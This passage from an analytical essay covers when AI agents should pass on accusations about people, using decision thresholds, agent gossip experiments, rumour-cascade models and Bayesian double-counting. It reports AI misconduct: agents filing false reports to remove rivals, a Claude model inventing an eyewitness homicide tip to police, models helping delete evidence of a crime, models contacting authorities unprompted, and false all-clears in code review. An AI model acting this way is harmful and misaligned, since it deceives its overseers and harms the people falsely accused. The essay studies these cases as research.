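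The number of recipients matters too. Ash sent its warning about Haman Harasha to at least 52 agents. Suppose a charge against Vale goes to 52 recipients, does one unit of harm per recipient if false, and can be acted on by only one of them, the anti-corruption office, if true. B stays at 9 while H rises to 52, so the threshold rises from 0.1 to 52/61, or about 0.85. An agent that is 90% sure exceeds this threshold but still shouldn't broadcast the charge, because its expected gain would be 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 52 = 2.9, compared with 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 from telling only the office. Exceeding the threshold shows only that relaying the charge is better than silence. Telling fewer people may be better still, as may checking first if the check is worth the trouble.

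### How much good does sharing reputations do?

One argument for passing on accusations more freely is that silence does more harm than it appears to, because groups whose members share what they know about one another cheat less. Two experiments with AI agents seem to support this.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents rate the partners they deal with, may gossip about them afterwards, and decide whom to deal with again. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with selfish personas and others with altruistic ones, took part in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary electricity-saving scheme, and an investment game in which the trustee could break a promise to share the proceeds. Over five runs of each, the final cooperation rates averaged 93%, 85% and 98%. Without ratings or gossip, they were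 9%, 19% and 17%.

Nearly all of the benefit came from agents remembering how their own partners had behaved. When Ren and colleagues removed only the gossip, cooperation rates were still 90%, 81% and 96%. When they kept the gossip and removed the ratings, the rates fell to 46%, 29% and 26%. In the electricity scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive. One agent, for example, said "I want to gossip about Isabella" before praising her attitude to the programme.

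*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests gossip in a harder setting, using a system called ALIGN. In its donation game, agents meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't reward or punish the donor directly, but it can post a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones. Donors become recipients in the next round. An agent that donates gives up c now and, if its good reputation brings it a donation, receives b one round later. If γ is the weight it gives to a payoff one round away, donating is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. Without the messages, the next partner doesn't know what the agent did, so a self-interested agent has no reason to donate.

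Eight language models played an open-ended version of this game with γ at 0.99. Without gossip, six of them never donated, and the other two donated 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100%. When ones and zeros replaced the written messages, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about which digit was good. Even with that convention, several models cooperated less than they had with words.

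RepuNet's listeners rated the credibility of gossip, partly by the gossiper's own reputation, but the experiment didn't plant lies to test whether these ratings would protect the victim. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* did include two colluding agents that refused every donation, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most of the models, the honest agents still did better than the colluders, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept refusing to donate. This is reassuring about the group, but the comparison uses average payoffs, which could be high even if the others had shunned one honest agent because of a lie. The paper's impact statement mentions malicious defamation and the unfair exclusion of individuals as risks of using such systems in the real world.

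Neither experiment provides much evidence about hearsay. In the donation game, the gossip comes from the recipient, who was there, and RepuNet's agents decide whether to gossip after dealing with the agent they would gossip about. The results support telling others what one has witnessed, but not repeating what a supplier's agent said about an inspector one has never dealt with.

Doug's warning to Mira about a researcher's requests was also first-hand. Nobody had asked the two agents to share information about people. Their owner had only reminded them to check their email and handle the replies, and each then posted a summary of its recent activities in a shared channel. Doug recognised the requests in Mira's summary and described how the researcher began with friendly talk about research, then asked for directory listings, and then asked for files to be moved. Mira could check this description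 against its own messages. The charge was also correct, since Shapira and colleagues themselves describe the episode as a failed attack. Had it been wrong, the researcher would have lost little more than some help with files. The warning was probably true, useful to Mira and nearly harmless if mistaken, so it passes the test easily.

### What happens when accusations pay

The formula treats p as given, but in a group p depends partly on what accusers stand to gain. If a report can get rid of a competitor, some agents will file false reports, which makes every report less credible.

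In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) ran three simulations: agents marketing products on social media, chatbot services competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Half of the agents were well behaved. In the main version, the other half ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and any report removed its target at once. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly behaved agents filed so many false reports that good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told them to do this. Some of the badly behaved agents, but none of the good ones, wrote in their reasoning that reporting was a way to eliminate competitors.

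In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain that a marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when those who overfish are removed. This suggests asking whether an accusation would serve the accuser just as well if it were false. A supplier whose work Vale has failed would be glad to see Vale go, corrupt or honest, so its accusation should change p very little. A supplier that has to pay the bribes has more reason to single out the inspectors who demand them.

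Ye and Steinhardt found that it helps to keep a reliability score for each agent and to increase the penalty with each further false report. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the naive rule while removing bad ones at the same rate. But a system can penalise a false report only if someone finds out that it was false, which may never happen with a private rumour about Vale.

### What the formula leaves out

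A true accusation can also do harm. Suppose Vale took a bribe thirty years ago, served a sentence for it and now works as a gardener. Telling the neighbours would help nobody, and it would hurt Vale. We can account for this by subtracting the harm of a true disclosure, C, from its benefit, B, which makes the threshold H/(H + B − C). When C is as large as B, the threshold reaches 1, so even certainty that the story is true doesn't justify passing it on.

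Fairness is harder to fit into the formula. In the earlier example, nineteen out of twenty inspectors in the district are corrupt. If the purchasing agent knows nothing else about Vale, p is 0.95, which is above even the strict threshold of 0.9. Under the formula, the agent could therefore denounce Vale to every buyer before anyone had accused Vale of anything. It could also denounce all twenty inspectors, knowing that one of them was innocent. That inspector could reasonably object that nothing they had done counted against them.

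A low threshold raises a similar problem. If an agent refers people to the anti-corruption office whenever p is just above 0.1, nearly nine out of ten of those it refers will be innocent. This may be the best policy for the public, but the innocent people bear the harm without having agreed to it. An agent can make this less unfair by choosing recipients who will hear the accused before doing anything drastic, which is another reason to tell the office rather than the buyers.

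Criminal courts give heavy weight to this kind of unfairness. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as a ratio of harms, with H at 10 and B at 1, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. The presumption of innocence also puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, so the accused need not prove anything.

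The presumption of innocence exists largely because the state can imprison people. A buyer who hires a different inspector imprisons no one, so it is unclear whether the presumption binds anyone outside a courtroom. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger takes up this question in *#BelieveWomen and the Presumption of Innocence* (2021), which sets the presumption beside the demand that people believe women who report sexual assault. Both have considerable force, and it is not obvious how one person could honour both. When agents relay accusations, it seems reasonable to keep at least the rule that the accused doesn't have to prove their innocence. Vale shouldn't have to prove a clean record to every agent that has heard the story, and couldn't do so without knowing that the story exists.

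### Do high stakes raise the evidence needed for belief?

So far, p has depended on the evidence, and the stakes have affected only what to do. Some philosophers think the stakes also affect which beliefs are justified. On this view, called moral encroachment, a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one.

*Doxastic Wronging* (2019), by Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, describes someone who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. At a reception they proudly resist the wine, but a visiting speaker spills some on their sleeve. At home, their spouse smells it and concludes that they have been drinking. The spouse has decent evidence and neither says nor does anything about it, but the sober partner may well feel wronged and want an apology. Basu and Schroeder think this reaction is right, and that a belief can wrong the person it is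 about. In *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019), Basu argues more generally that we should take care over what we believe about people as well as how we treat them.

Bolinger defends a related view in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), which discusses inferences such as concluding that a man at a school is a janitor because most people of his ethnic background there are janitors. Bolinger objects to *accepting* that he is a janitor, which means treating it as settled and no longer allowing that it might be false. When a mistake would harm the man, a high probability isn't enough to justify accepting the conclusion. The same reasoning would explain what is wrong with denouncing Vale based on the district's statistics.

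The obvious reply is that belief should depend on the evidence, and stakes should affect only action. How much a suspicion hurts has no bearing on whether the person drank. Georgi Gardiner argues similarly in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that when a belief about someone seems morally objectionable, the believer has often handled the evidence badly, or the wrong lies in something other than the belief. The spouse's mistake, for instance, may have been to draw a conclusion without asking first.

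The purchasing agent also has a practical reason to keep the stakes out of p. The anti-corruption office's standard for opening a case already accounts for the harm to innocent inspectors. If the agent had lowered p to spare Vale before reporting it, that harm would have been counted twice, and the office might fail to open a case that it should have opened. Most defenders of moral encroachment can accept this, since their view is about outright belief and doesn't require adjusting probabilities.

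For most decisions about relaying an accusation, it doesn't matter which side is right about moral encroachment, because both agree that the stakes bear on actions, and relaying is an action. The dispute matters more for what an agent stores, since a line in a memory file such as "Vale, bribery concerns" is the closest thing an AI agent has to a private opinion. An agent can later repeat that note as a plain assertion, so writing it is less harmless than it seems. Storing the charge without its source also begins to treat it as settled, in Bolinger's sense. An agent should therefore apply the stricter standard when it writes the note, even if critics of moral encroachment are right about belief.

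### When demands for proof silence victims

All this caution protects the accused. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who warned against gullibility) is the best-known critic of a different failing, believing people too little. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her by contrasting female intuition with facts. She has good reasons for her suspicion, but none that he will count as proof.

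An accused person can suffer the same injustice. In Fricker's other main example, from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape because the jurors cannot bring themselves to believe his word against a white woman's. So the remedy can't be to believe accusers whatever they say.

The threshold does not protect against prejudice, because prejudice can affect the estimate of p. Suppose two tenants give an AI agent equally good accounts of being hit by their landlord. The agent puts p at 0.2 for the fluent writer and at 0.05 for the one who makes grammatical mistakes. With a threshold of 0.1, it forwards the first complaint and drops the second. The agent has treated the second tenant unjustly, even though it applied the same rule to both.

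A high standard of evidence can silence people even when no one is prejudiced against them. Harassment and assault often happen without witnesses, whereas invoice fraud leaves documents. An agent that relays only documented accusations will pass on more complaints about invoices than about assaults, regardless of which is more common or more serious.

A victim who describes what happened to her is giving a first-hand account, but she often needs a friend, a union official or, increasingly, software that sorts complaints to pass it to someone who can act on it. For each of them, the account is hearsay. If they all demand proof first, nobody with the power to investigate will ever hear it. This is a strong argument for setting a low threshold when the recipient is competent and discreet, as the formula already does.

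The conflict is sharper where no competent recipient exists. Women in an industry sometimes warn one another privately about a man whom their employers refuse to investigate. B is large because a woman who receives the warning can avoid being alone with him. H is also large because an innocent man might lose friends and work without getting a hearing. It would be wrong to tell these women to wait until they are 90% sure, and the law gives some of these warnings partial protection. But the argument depends on the warning staying among people who are at risk, so it doesn't justify an agent sending the accusation to all its contacts.

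### Should AI models report suspected crimes?

An AI model that finds signs of a crime while working for someone has to decide how to respond with much less context than most human employees have. The issue became prominent in 2025, when Anthropic described tests of its model Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about what looked like serious wrongdoing by its user when its instructions told it to take initiative and it was able to send messages.

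A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly, *whistle blowing models*, objects that reporting by models would send false positives "through the roof" and endanger living people, above all those who think differently or are merely curious. Some arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose a model works in a million offices, 100 of which hide a serious fraud. If it detects 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest offices, it will report 99 guilty offices and 9,999 innocent ones, so p for any single report will be about 0.01. That is well below even the anti-corruption office's threshold of 0.1. To reach that threshold, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 honest offices. Someone who wanted to hurt a rival could also plant documents for the model to find.

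A false report reached the police in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder that included a form for tips. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

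The police treated the tip as spam and never investigated it. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). H also includes harm to people other than the accused. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's statement that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

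The case shows a weakness in the argument for low thresholds. One may send the police a weak allegation because they can investigate it, but they have to decide which tips to pursue, and they can only do that sensibly if whoever sends a tip is honest about its grounds. This tip presented an invention as an eyewitness's memory. If anyone had believed it, detectives might have started looking for a person near that street who fitted some description from elsewhere in the file. The case doesn't show how often a model that suspects a crime would be wrong, because this model was filling in a form and had no suspicion to report.

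Agents can also do harm by staying silent. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a simulated company where the prompt asked them to help suppress evidence of a crime to protect the firm's profits. Most of them helped, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. Four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, consistently behaved well. According to the paper, these four may have trained on similar scenarios, since an Anthropic experiment inspired this one, or may have recognised that they were being tested.

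Those models could have done much better without accusing anybody. Refusing to delete a file does almost no harm if the suspicion is mistaken, because the file is still there and the company can explain itself. H is tiny, so even a slight suspicion is enough to justify refusing. Writing to the police about a named manager requires much stronger grounds. An agent can therefore refuse to help because of a suspicion that is too weak to justify an accusation, and the reasons for not accusing someone don't excuse helping with a cover-up.

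Frontier models report misconduct to the people they work with when they have seen the evidence themselves, at least in small teams. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested five models on a code-review task in which someone had deleted entries from a log. Each model worked with a single teammate in 36 runs, and in all 180 runs the model opened the log and reported the deletion. But the two Claude models, Opus and Fable, gave false all-clears significantly more often with sixteen teammates than with four or eight. An operator who relies on agents to report misconduct internally should not assume that adding more agents makes this safer.

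Internal reporting also fails when the person in charge is committing the crime, because telling them only gives them time to destroy the evidence. A human employee might then go to a regulator. For a model, one alternative is to have staff at its developer review the conversation and decide what to do. Anthropic already does something like this when users threaten violence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports two such referrals within six weeks, this one and another concerning a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

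Human review removes part of the uncertainty. The company has the conversation, so the police don't have to rely on a model's account of what the user wrote. It is still uncertain whether the user meant it, because people write violent things for many reasons, including fiction and despair. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral. Without one, users cannot tell how likely a threat has to look before the company calls the police, or how much weight the company gives to the harm of being wrong.

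## How an accusation spreads through a network

So far, H has covered only the harm from the purchasing agent's own recipients. If some of them pass the charge on, and some of their contacts do too, Vale may lose work with buyers the purchasing agent has never heard of. A cascade is the spread of one claim from a starting point through successive acts of sharing, and H should include the harm from the whole cascade. Mathematicians have studied how large cascades get since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to run them with language models in place of people.

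### Why some people never hear a rumour

Daryl Daley and David Kendall's model, from the 1960s, is the classic one. It divides a closed population into three groups. *Ignorants* have not heard the rumour, *spreaders* have heard it and are telling others, and *stiflers* have heard it but no longer tell anyone. At the start there is one spreader and everyone else is an ignorant. People then meet in random pairs:

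- When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader.
- When two spreaders meet, each finds that the other already knows, and both become stiflers.
- When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler.

Other meetings change nothing, and the rumour ends when no spreaders are left. Maki and Thompson later simplified the model. In their version, a spreader calls someone at random, and if that person already knows the rumour, only the caller stops spreading it.

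In both versions, about a fifth of a large population never hears the rumour. Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*, give the fraction as 0.203188. One can find it in the Maki–Thompson version by counting calls. Let x be the fraction who never hear. Everyone who hears the rumour learns it from one successful call, and later makes exactly one unsuccessful call, after which they stop. That makes two calls per hearer, or 2(1 − x) calls per member of the population. The calls land at random, so the chance that all of them miss a particular person is e^(−2(1 − x)). This chance must equal x:

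x = e^(−2(1 − x)).

The only solution other than x = 1, where nobody hears the rumour, is about 0.203. *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025) proves that in both versions, the share of the population spreading the rumour at any one time peaks at about 31%.

The 20% who never hear the rumour depends on the rules for stopping. A writer named Hayes mixed up the two models in a simulation, and about 28% of his population never heard it. If a spreader who reaches an informed person stops only half the time, Lebensztayn and colleagues' formula puts the share at 6%. The stopping rules matter for AI agents because people tire of telling a story that everybody knows, while an agent that answers questions from a memory file has no such reason to stop.

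Rumours in these models are also very hard to contain. Lebensztayn and colleagues include a variant in which some people drop the rumour as soon as they hear it. Even if only one hearer in five passes it on, their formula implies that about 31% of the population will hear it. These rumours don't have to be catching enough to pass a threshold, as an infectious disease must to cause an epidemic. Early on, spreaders hardly ever meet anyone who already knows the rumour, so they keep talking until they find listeners who will pass it on.

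That is unrealistic for an agent with ten contacts, which soon runs out of agents to tell. *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021) studies the Maki–Thompson model on a branching, tree-like network and finds that a threshold does appear. In such a network, every spreader except the first has at least one neighbour who already knows the rumour, because that neighbour passed it on. A model with a threshold is the better guide for agents with a limited list of contacts.

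### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer creates. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. Suppose each agent that shares the accusation against Vale sends it to 10 contacts, and each contact has a 0.2 chance of sharing it in turn. Then R is 10 × 0.2 = 2. One sharer leads to two more on average, those two lead to four, and the tenth round of sharing adds about a thousand.

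When R is below 1, each hop adds fewer sharers than the last, and the average cascade has

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

sharers, including the one who started it. Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez (2023), in *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation*, use this kind of model, a branching process, to study people who recognise that a claim is false and don't pass it on. A cascade can go on indefinitely only if R is greater than 1.

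Now suppose half of the agents check an accusation before sharing it, and 80% of those who check a false one drop it. Checking then removes 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the sharing, and R falls from 2 to 1.2, so a false accusation can still spread. If 70% of agents check, R is 0.88, and the average cascade ends after about eight sharers.

| Agents that check | R | Chance that the cascade takes off | Average number of sharers when R is below 1 |
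|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 84% | – |
| 50% | 1.2 | 34% | – |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0 | 2.3 |

A cascade with R above 1 may still die out because the first few contacts happen not to share. The third column gives the chance that it survives, assuming that every contact decides independently and the supply of new contacts is unlimited. When half the agents check, this chance falls from 84% to 34%. Checking therefore helps even before enough agents do it to bring R below 1, which in this example takes 62.5% of them.

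One careful agent among a thousand careless ones hardly changes R, and most of the contacts it doesn't tell will hear the charge from somebody else. Where R is already 0.88, an agent that drops the charge prevents about eight acts of sharing on average, counting its own. An agent's care therefore protects Vale better when other agents are careful too. The exception is an agent at the very start of the cascade. If the supplier's agent told only the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent can end the cascade by saying nothing, however careless everyone else is. But it usually can't know that nobody else was told.

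A cascade that dies out can still do Vale a lot of damage, because R doesn't include agents who hear the charge but don't pass it on, and Vale has to worry about them too. If eight agents each share the charge with ten contacts, about 80 agents can hear it.

The number of contacts matters as much as the checking. If every sharer contacted 52 agents, roughly as Ash did, and each recipient had a 0.2 chance of sharing, R would be 10.4. If every agent then checked, and 80% of the checks worked, R would still be about 2.1. Checks of that quality can't stop a claim from spreading when agents share it so widely, so agents would also have to send it to fewer recipients.

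Objecting to a false claim also limits its spread more than quietly dropping it. In Gomez and colleagues' second model, a person who recognises a falsehood also gets the sender to stop telling others. When each sharer has two contacts and each contact has a 49% chance of sharing, the average cascade shrinks from 50 sharers to fewer than four. Objections also reduce spread in the example where half the agents check and R is 1.2. Suppose agents check only claims they would otherwise have shared, and tell the sender when a claim is false. If the sender tells its contacts one at a time and stops at the first objection, R falls to about 0.85.

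This works only if the sender tells its contacts one by one and listens. Ash emailed its whole list at once, so any objection would have come too late to stop the mailing. And the agents on Moltbook seldom objected to one another's verdicts.

A branching process ignores overlap between people's contacts, so it describes the early part of a cascade best. Gomez and colleagues looked at about 2,300 Twitter cascades and found roughly exponential growth at first, as the model predicts. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) uses the same mathematics to predict the size and depth of retweet cascades. According to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, most cascades on social media stop early and a few grow explosively. An average of eight sharers can therefore come from many accusations that barely spread and a few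 that reach hundreds of agents.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence on whether falsehoods spread further than truths comes from a study of people. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades back to their beginnings, using stories that fact-checking organisations had ruled true or false. According to the survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), false stories reached more people than true ones and passed through more hops in every category, including politics, science and business. The top 1% of false tweets reached more than 1,000 users, which true ones rarely did, and false stories reached the same number of people six times as fast. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), Maurya, Shukla and colleagues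 note that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral attributed the difference mainly to people rather than bots.

The cascades also differed in shape. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* explains the usual measures, which are depth, the length of a cascade's longest chain of reposts, and breadth, the largest number of reposts at any one depth. A celebrity's post that a million followers repost directly is broad but shallow. False stories tended to be deeper as well as broader, which suggested that they might spread differently, from person to person.

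Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this idea in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deeper than small ones regardless of content, because a long chain requires many reposts. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories with cascades of the same size, the differences in shape largely disappeared. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after the same adjustment, which shows that the method can detect real differences. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness".

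In the terms used above, false news has a higher R. A small difference in people's behaviour can be enough to cause this. With ten contacts per sharer, raising each contact's chance of sharing from 0.08 to 0.09 raises R from 0.8 to 0.9 and doubles the average cascade from five sharers to ten.

Researchers disagree about whether true and false rumours spread by the same mechanism. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and found signs of herding in the spread of false rumours, with more sharing deeper in the cascade. If that is right, a contact's chance of sharing a false story changes as the story travels, and a single R can't describe its spread. But depth is hard to measure on Twitter because the platform attributes every repost to the original poster, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social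 network dynamics* (2024) points out. Researchers have to guess who reposted from whom, and they can make more errors in larger cascades. The number of reposts doesn't depend on these guesses, so the finding that false stories reached more people is more reliable than any finding about how deep they went.

It is also unclear why false stories were more infectious. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share news for the same social reasons they gossip, without much concern for truth. Mistaking a false story for a true one gives people no extra reason to share it, so something else about false stories must attract them, perhaps that they are more striking. This explanation is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it is unconfirmed. If it is right, a lurid accusation should spread faster than a dull one, whether or not either is true. The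 Twitter data can't confirm this for an accusation like the one against Vale, because fact-checkers rule only on stories that have already attracted attention.

### Cascades among language-model agents

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) reports simulated cascades in networks of 1,000 AI agents. A few randomly chosen agents first share a post. The simulation then shows the post to each agent that follows any of them, along with the number of accounts the agent follows and how many of those support the post. The agent decides whether to share it. If it declines, it decides again whenever more of the accounts it follows have shared the post. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

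The example with R = 2 gave every contact a fixed 0.2 chance of sharing, but how often Baumann and Starnini's agents shared a post depended on their contacts and on the post itself. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. So neither the number nor the proportion of sharing contacts was enough to predict what an agent would do. The post made the most difference for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents shared the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, at most 23% of the time.

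Because agents were more willing to share what many of their contacts had shared, some cascades had a tipping point. In networks with a few highly connected agents, a post reached at least half of the network only if enough agents had shared it at the start. This threshold ranged from 6% to 15% of agents, depending on the post, and cascades that started below it stayed small. If accusations spread the same way, a single agent with a grudge against Vale might not spread an accusation far, while someone who controls a hundred agents could use the same accusation to turn most of the network against Vale. The agents that joined in would be treating other agents' sharing as if it were evidence.

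Repeated exposure also made the agents more likely to share the accusation at some point. An agent with a 0.2 chance of sharing each time it decides has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of sharing at least once in five decisions. This assumes that the agent decides afresh each time, as Baumann and Starnini's agents did because they had no memory. An agent that remembered checking the accusation and finding nothing to support it might go much longer without sharing it.

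Baumann and Starnini also showed that testing a single agent can predict a cascade, provided the tests cover the situations the agent will face. They measured how often the model shared each post for nearly every possible number of contacts up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. Random draws based on these measurements closely reproduced most of the full simulations. When they ignored how many contacts an agent had, the predictions were often badly wrong. An operator who sees an agent decline to pass on an accusation once has therefore learned little about what the agent will do after thirty of its contacts have repeated it.

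These results come from one small model, mistral:7b, under a single prompt that described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. The posts were political opinions, such as that migration must be limited, which an agent can't check the way it might check whether Vale took a bribe. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the simulation decided by coin toss whether the agent shared the post. That may be reasonable for a study of opinions, but in a study of accusations the refusals are the most important thing to count.

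Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary rumours in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*. Their agents, running on GPT-4o mini, read their friends' posts, wrote their own and reported which rumours they believed. The four rumours were that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is not dead, that a living dinosaur has turned up in Yellowstone, that real people operate language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer. The share of agents persuaded ranged from 0% to 83%, depending on the rumour, the network, the agents' personas and who heard the rumour first.

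Some of this variation is unsurprising, because each persona specified how willing the agent was to accept and spread rumours. Rumours spread most in a "small-world" network, where agents had only four friends on average, and less in a copy of a real Facebook network, where they had about twenty. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with many friends see more varied information, which protects them. But every run lasted 500 posts, so the 168 agents in the Facebook network posted about three times each, while the 100 agents in each of the other networks posted about five times. This could account for some of the difference.

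Agents mostly dismissed the rumours about history and engineering, but were more receptive to those about nature and health. Hu and colleagues think the model's training had covered the first two subjects better, though they couldn't verify this. If they are right, agents are more likely to believe an accusation against a private person such as Vale. A model trained on the fact that Ceaușescu died in 1989 can reject the rumour without consulting anyone, but its training included nothing about a particular building inspector that could contradict the charge.

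All four of Hu and colleagues' rumours spread widely when they began with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) report a similar pattern for errors in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. They let agents choose whom to listen to while answering questions together, then fixed the resulting network and followed true and false claims through it for five rounds. False claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often reached only those agents' neighbours. True evidence also spread better from the centre. However, the plotted results compare networks with reliable central agents to networks with unreliable ones, so the evidence about position alone is less direct than these findings suggest.

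They also found, more worryingly for the accused, that agents told to explain answers generally gained more influence than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. Nobody had told the agents to prefer explainers. If networks of deployed agents develop the same way, an agent that checks accusations may end up where few others hear its objections. Giving less weight to what explainers told verifiers made the answers modestly more accurate.

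In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) estimated R for false claims among AI agents by having six agents answer 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. Without any defence, R was 1.08. It fell to 0.81 when the system verified claims against outside sources, limited some exchanges, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated the worst of them. In networks with hubs, R was 1.21 without these measures and 0.92 with them. As in the example above, a moderate reduction in sharing can bring R below 1. But in a group of six, there are soon no agents left to convince, so the estimates are of little use for predicting how far a claim would travel among thousands.

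Agents in such teams may share information without deciding to. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) represents a team as a network in which a link means that one agent's output automatically becomes part of another's prompt. The second agent may adopt a falsehood simply because it is in the prompt. In a system built like this, the operator chooses how many contacts each agent has.

### From simulations to deployed agents

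None of these studies measured R for an accusation against a person, and none used agents that were doing real work. Even the log from the Harasha test shows roughly how many agents Ash contacted but not how many of them passed the warning on, and R depends on both. The simulations are better at showing what can affect spread, such as the number of agents that start a cascade and how well connected they are. They are no basis for expecting that 6% of a real network, or any other particular percentage, would be enough to tip it. They also mostly treat a claim as fixed, whereas real agents may reword an accusation at every hop.

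Many deployed agents run on the same model, which would change the arithmetic. The example with R = 0.88 assumed that each agent's check succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that all the agents that check use the same model and the same sources, so that a false accusation that fools one of them fools them all. With 70% of agents checking, R is then 0.6 for the four in five false accusations that the check catches, and 2 for the fifth. The average is still 0.88, so an operator who looked only at the average would think the network was safe, even though one false accusation in five would spread as if no agent had checked it.

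How long agents keep an accusation also affects how far it spreads. In the rumour models, spreaders seek people out to tell them, but the purchasing agent may speak about Vale only when another agent asks, so its contacts are all the agents that ask while the accusation is on file. If one agent asks each month and the purchasing agent keeps its note for two years, the accusation reaches 24 agents. If every agent does the same, and each agent that hears the accusation has a 0.2 chance of storing it and repeating it when asked, R is 4.8, even though no agent mentions Vale more than once a month. If agents deleted unverified accusations after four months, R would be 0.8.

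## When several reports are really one report

An accusation that agents keep on file is likely to reach the purchasing agent more than once. Suppose three more agents tell the purchasing agent in the same month that Vale takes bribes. The four reports may not be much stronger evidence than one, even though they appear to be.

Say that before hearing anything, the agent puts the chance that Vale took bribes at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Say also that a source is three times as likely to accuse Vale if the charge is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is to multiply the odds by this ratio. One report makes the odds 3 to 19, or about 14%. If four sources reached their views separately, each multiplies the odds by 3:

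1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/19,

which is a probability of 81%.

Suppose only the supplier's agent had a source, and the other three copied its message. They would have copied it whether it was true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1, and the purchasing agent's estimate stays at 14% after all four messages.

The mistake can easily change what the agent does. In an earlier example, the agent needed to be 90% sure before telling other buyers. If it counted five copies of one report as five separate reports, it would be 93% sure and would accuse Vale to every buyer, even though there was really about an 86% chance that Vale was innocent.

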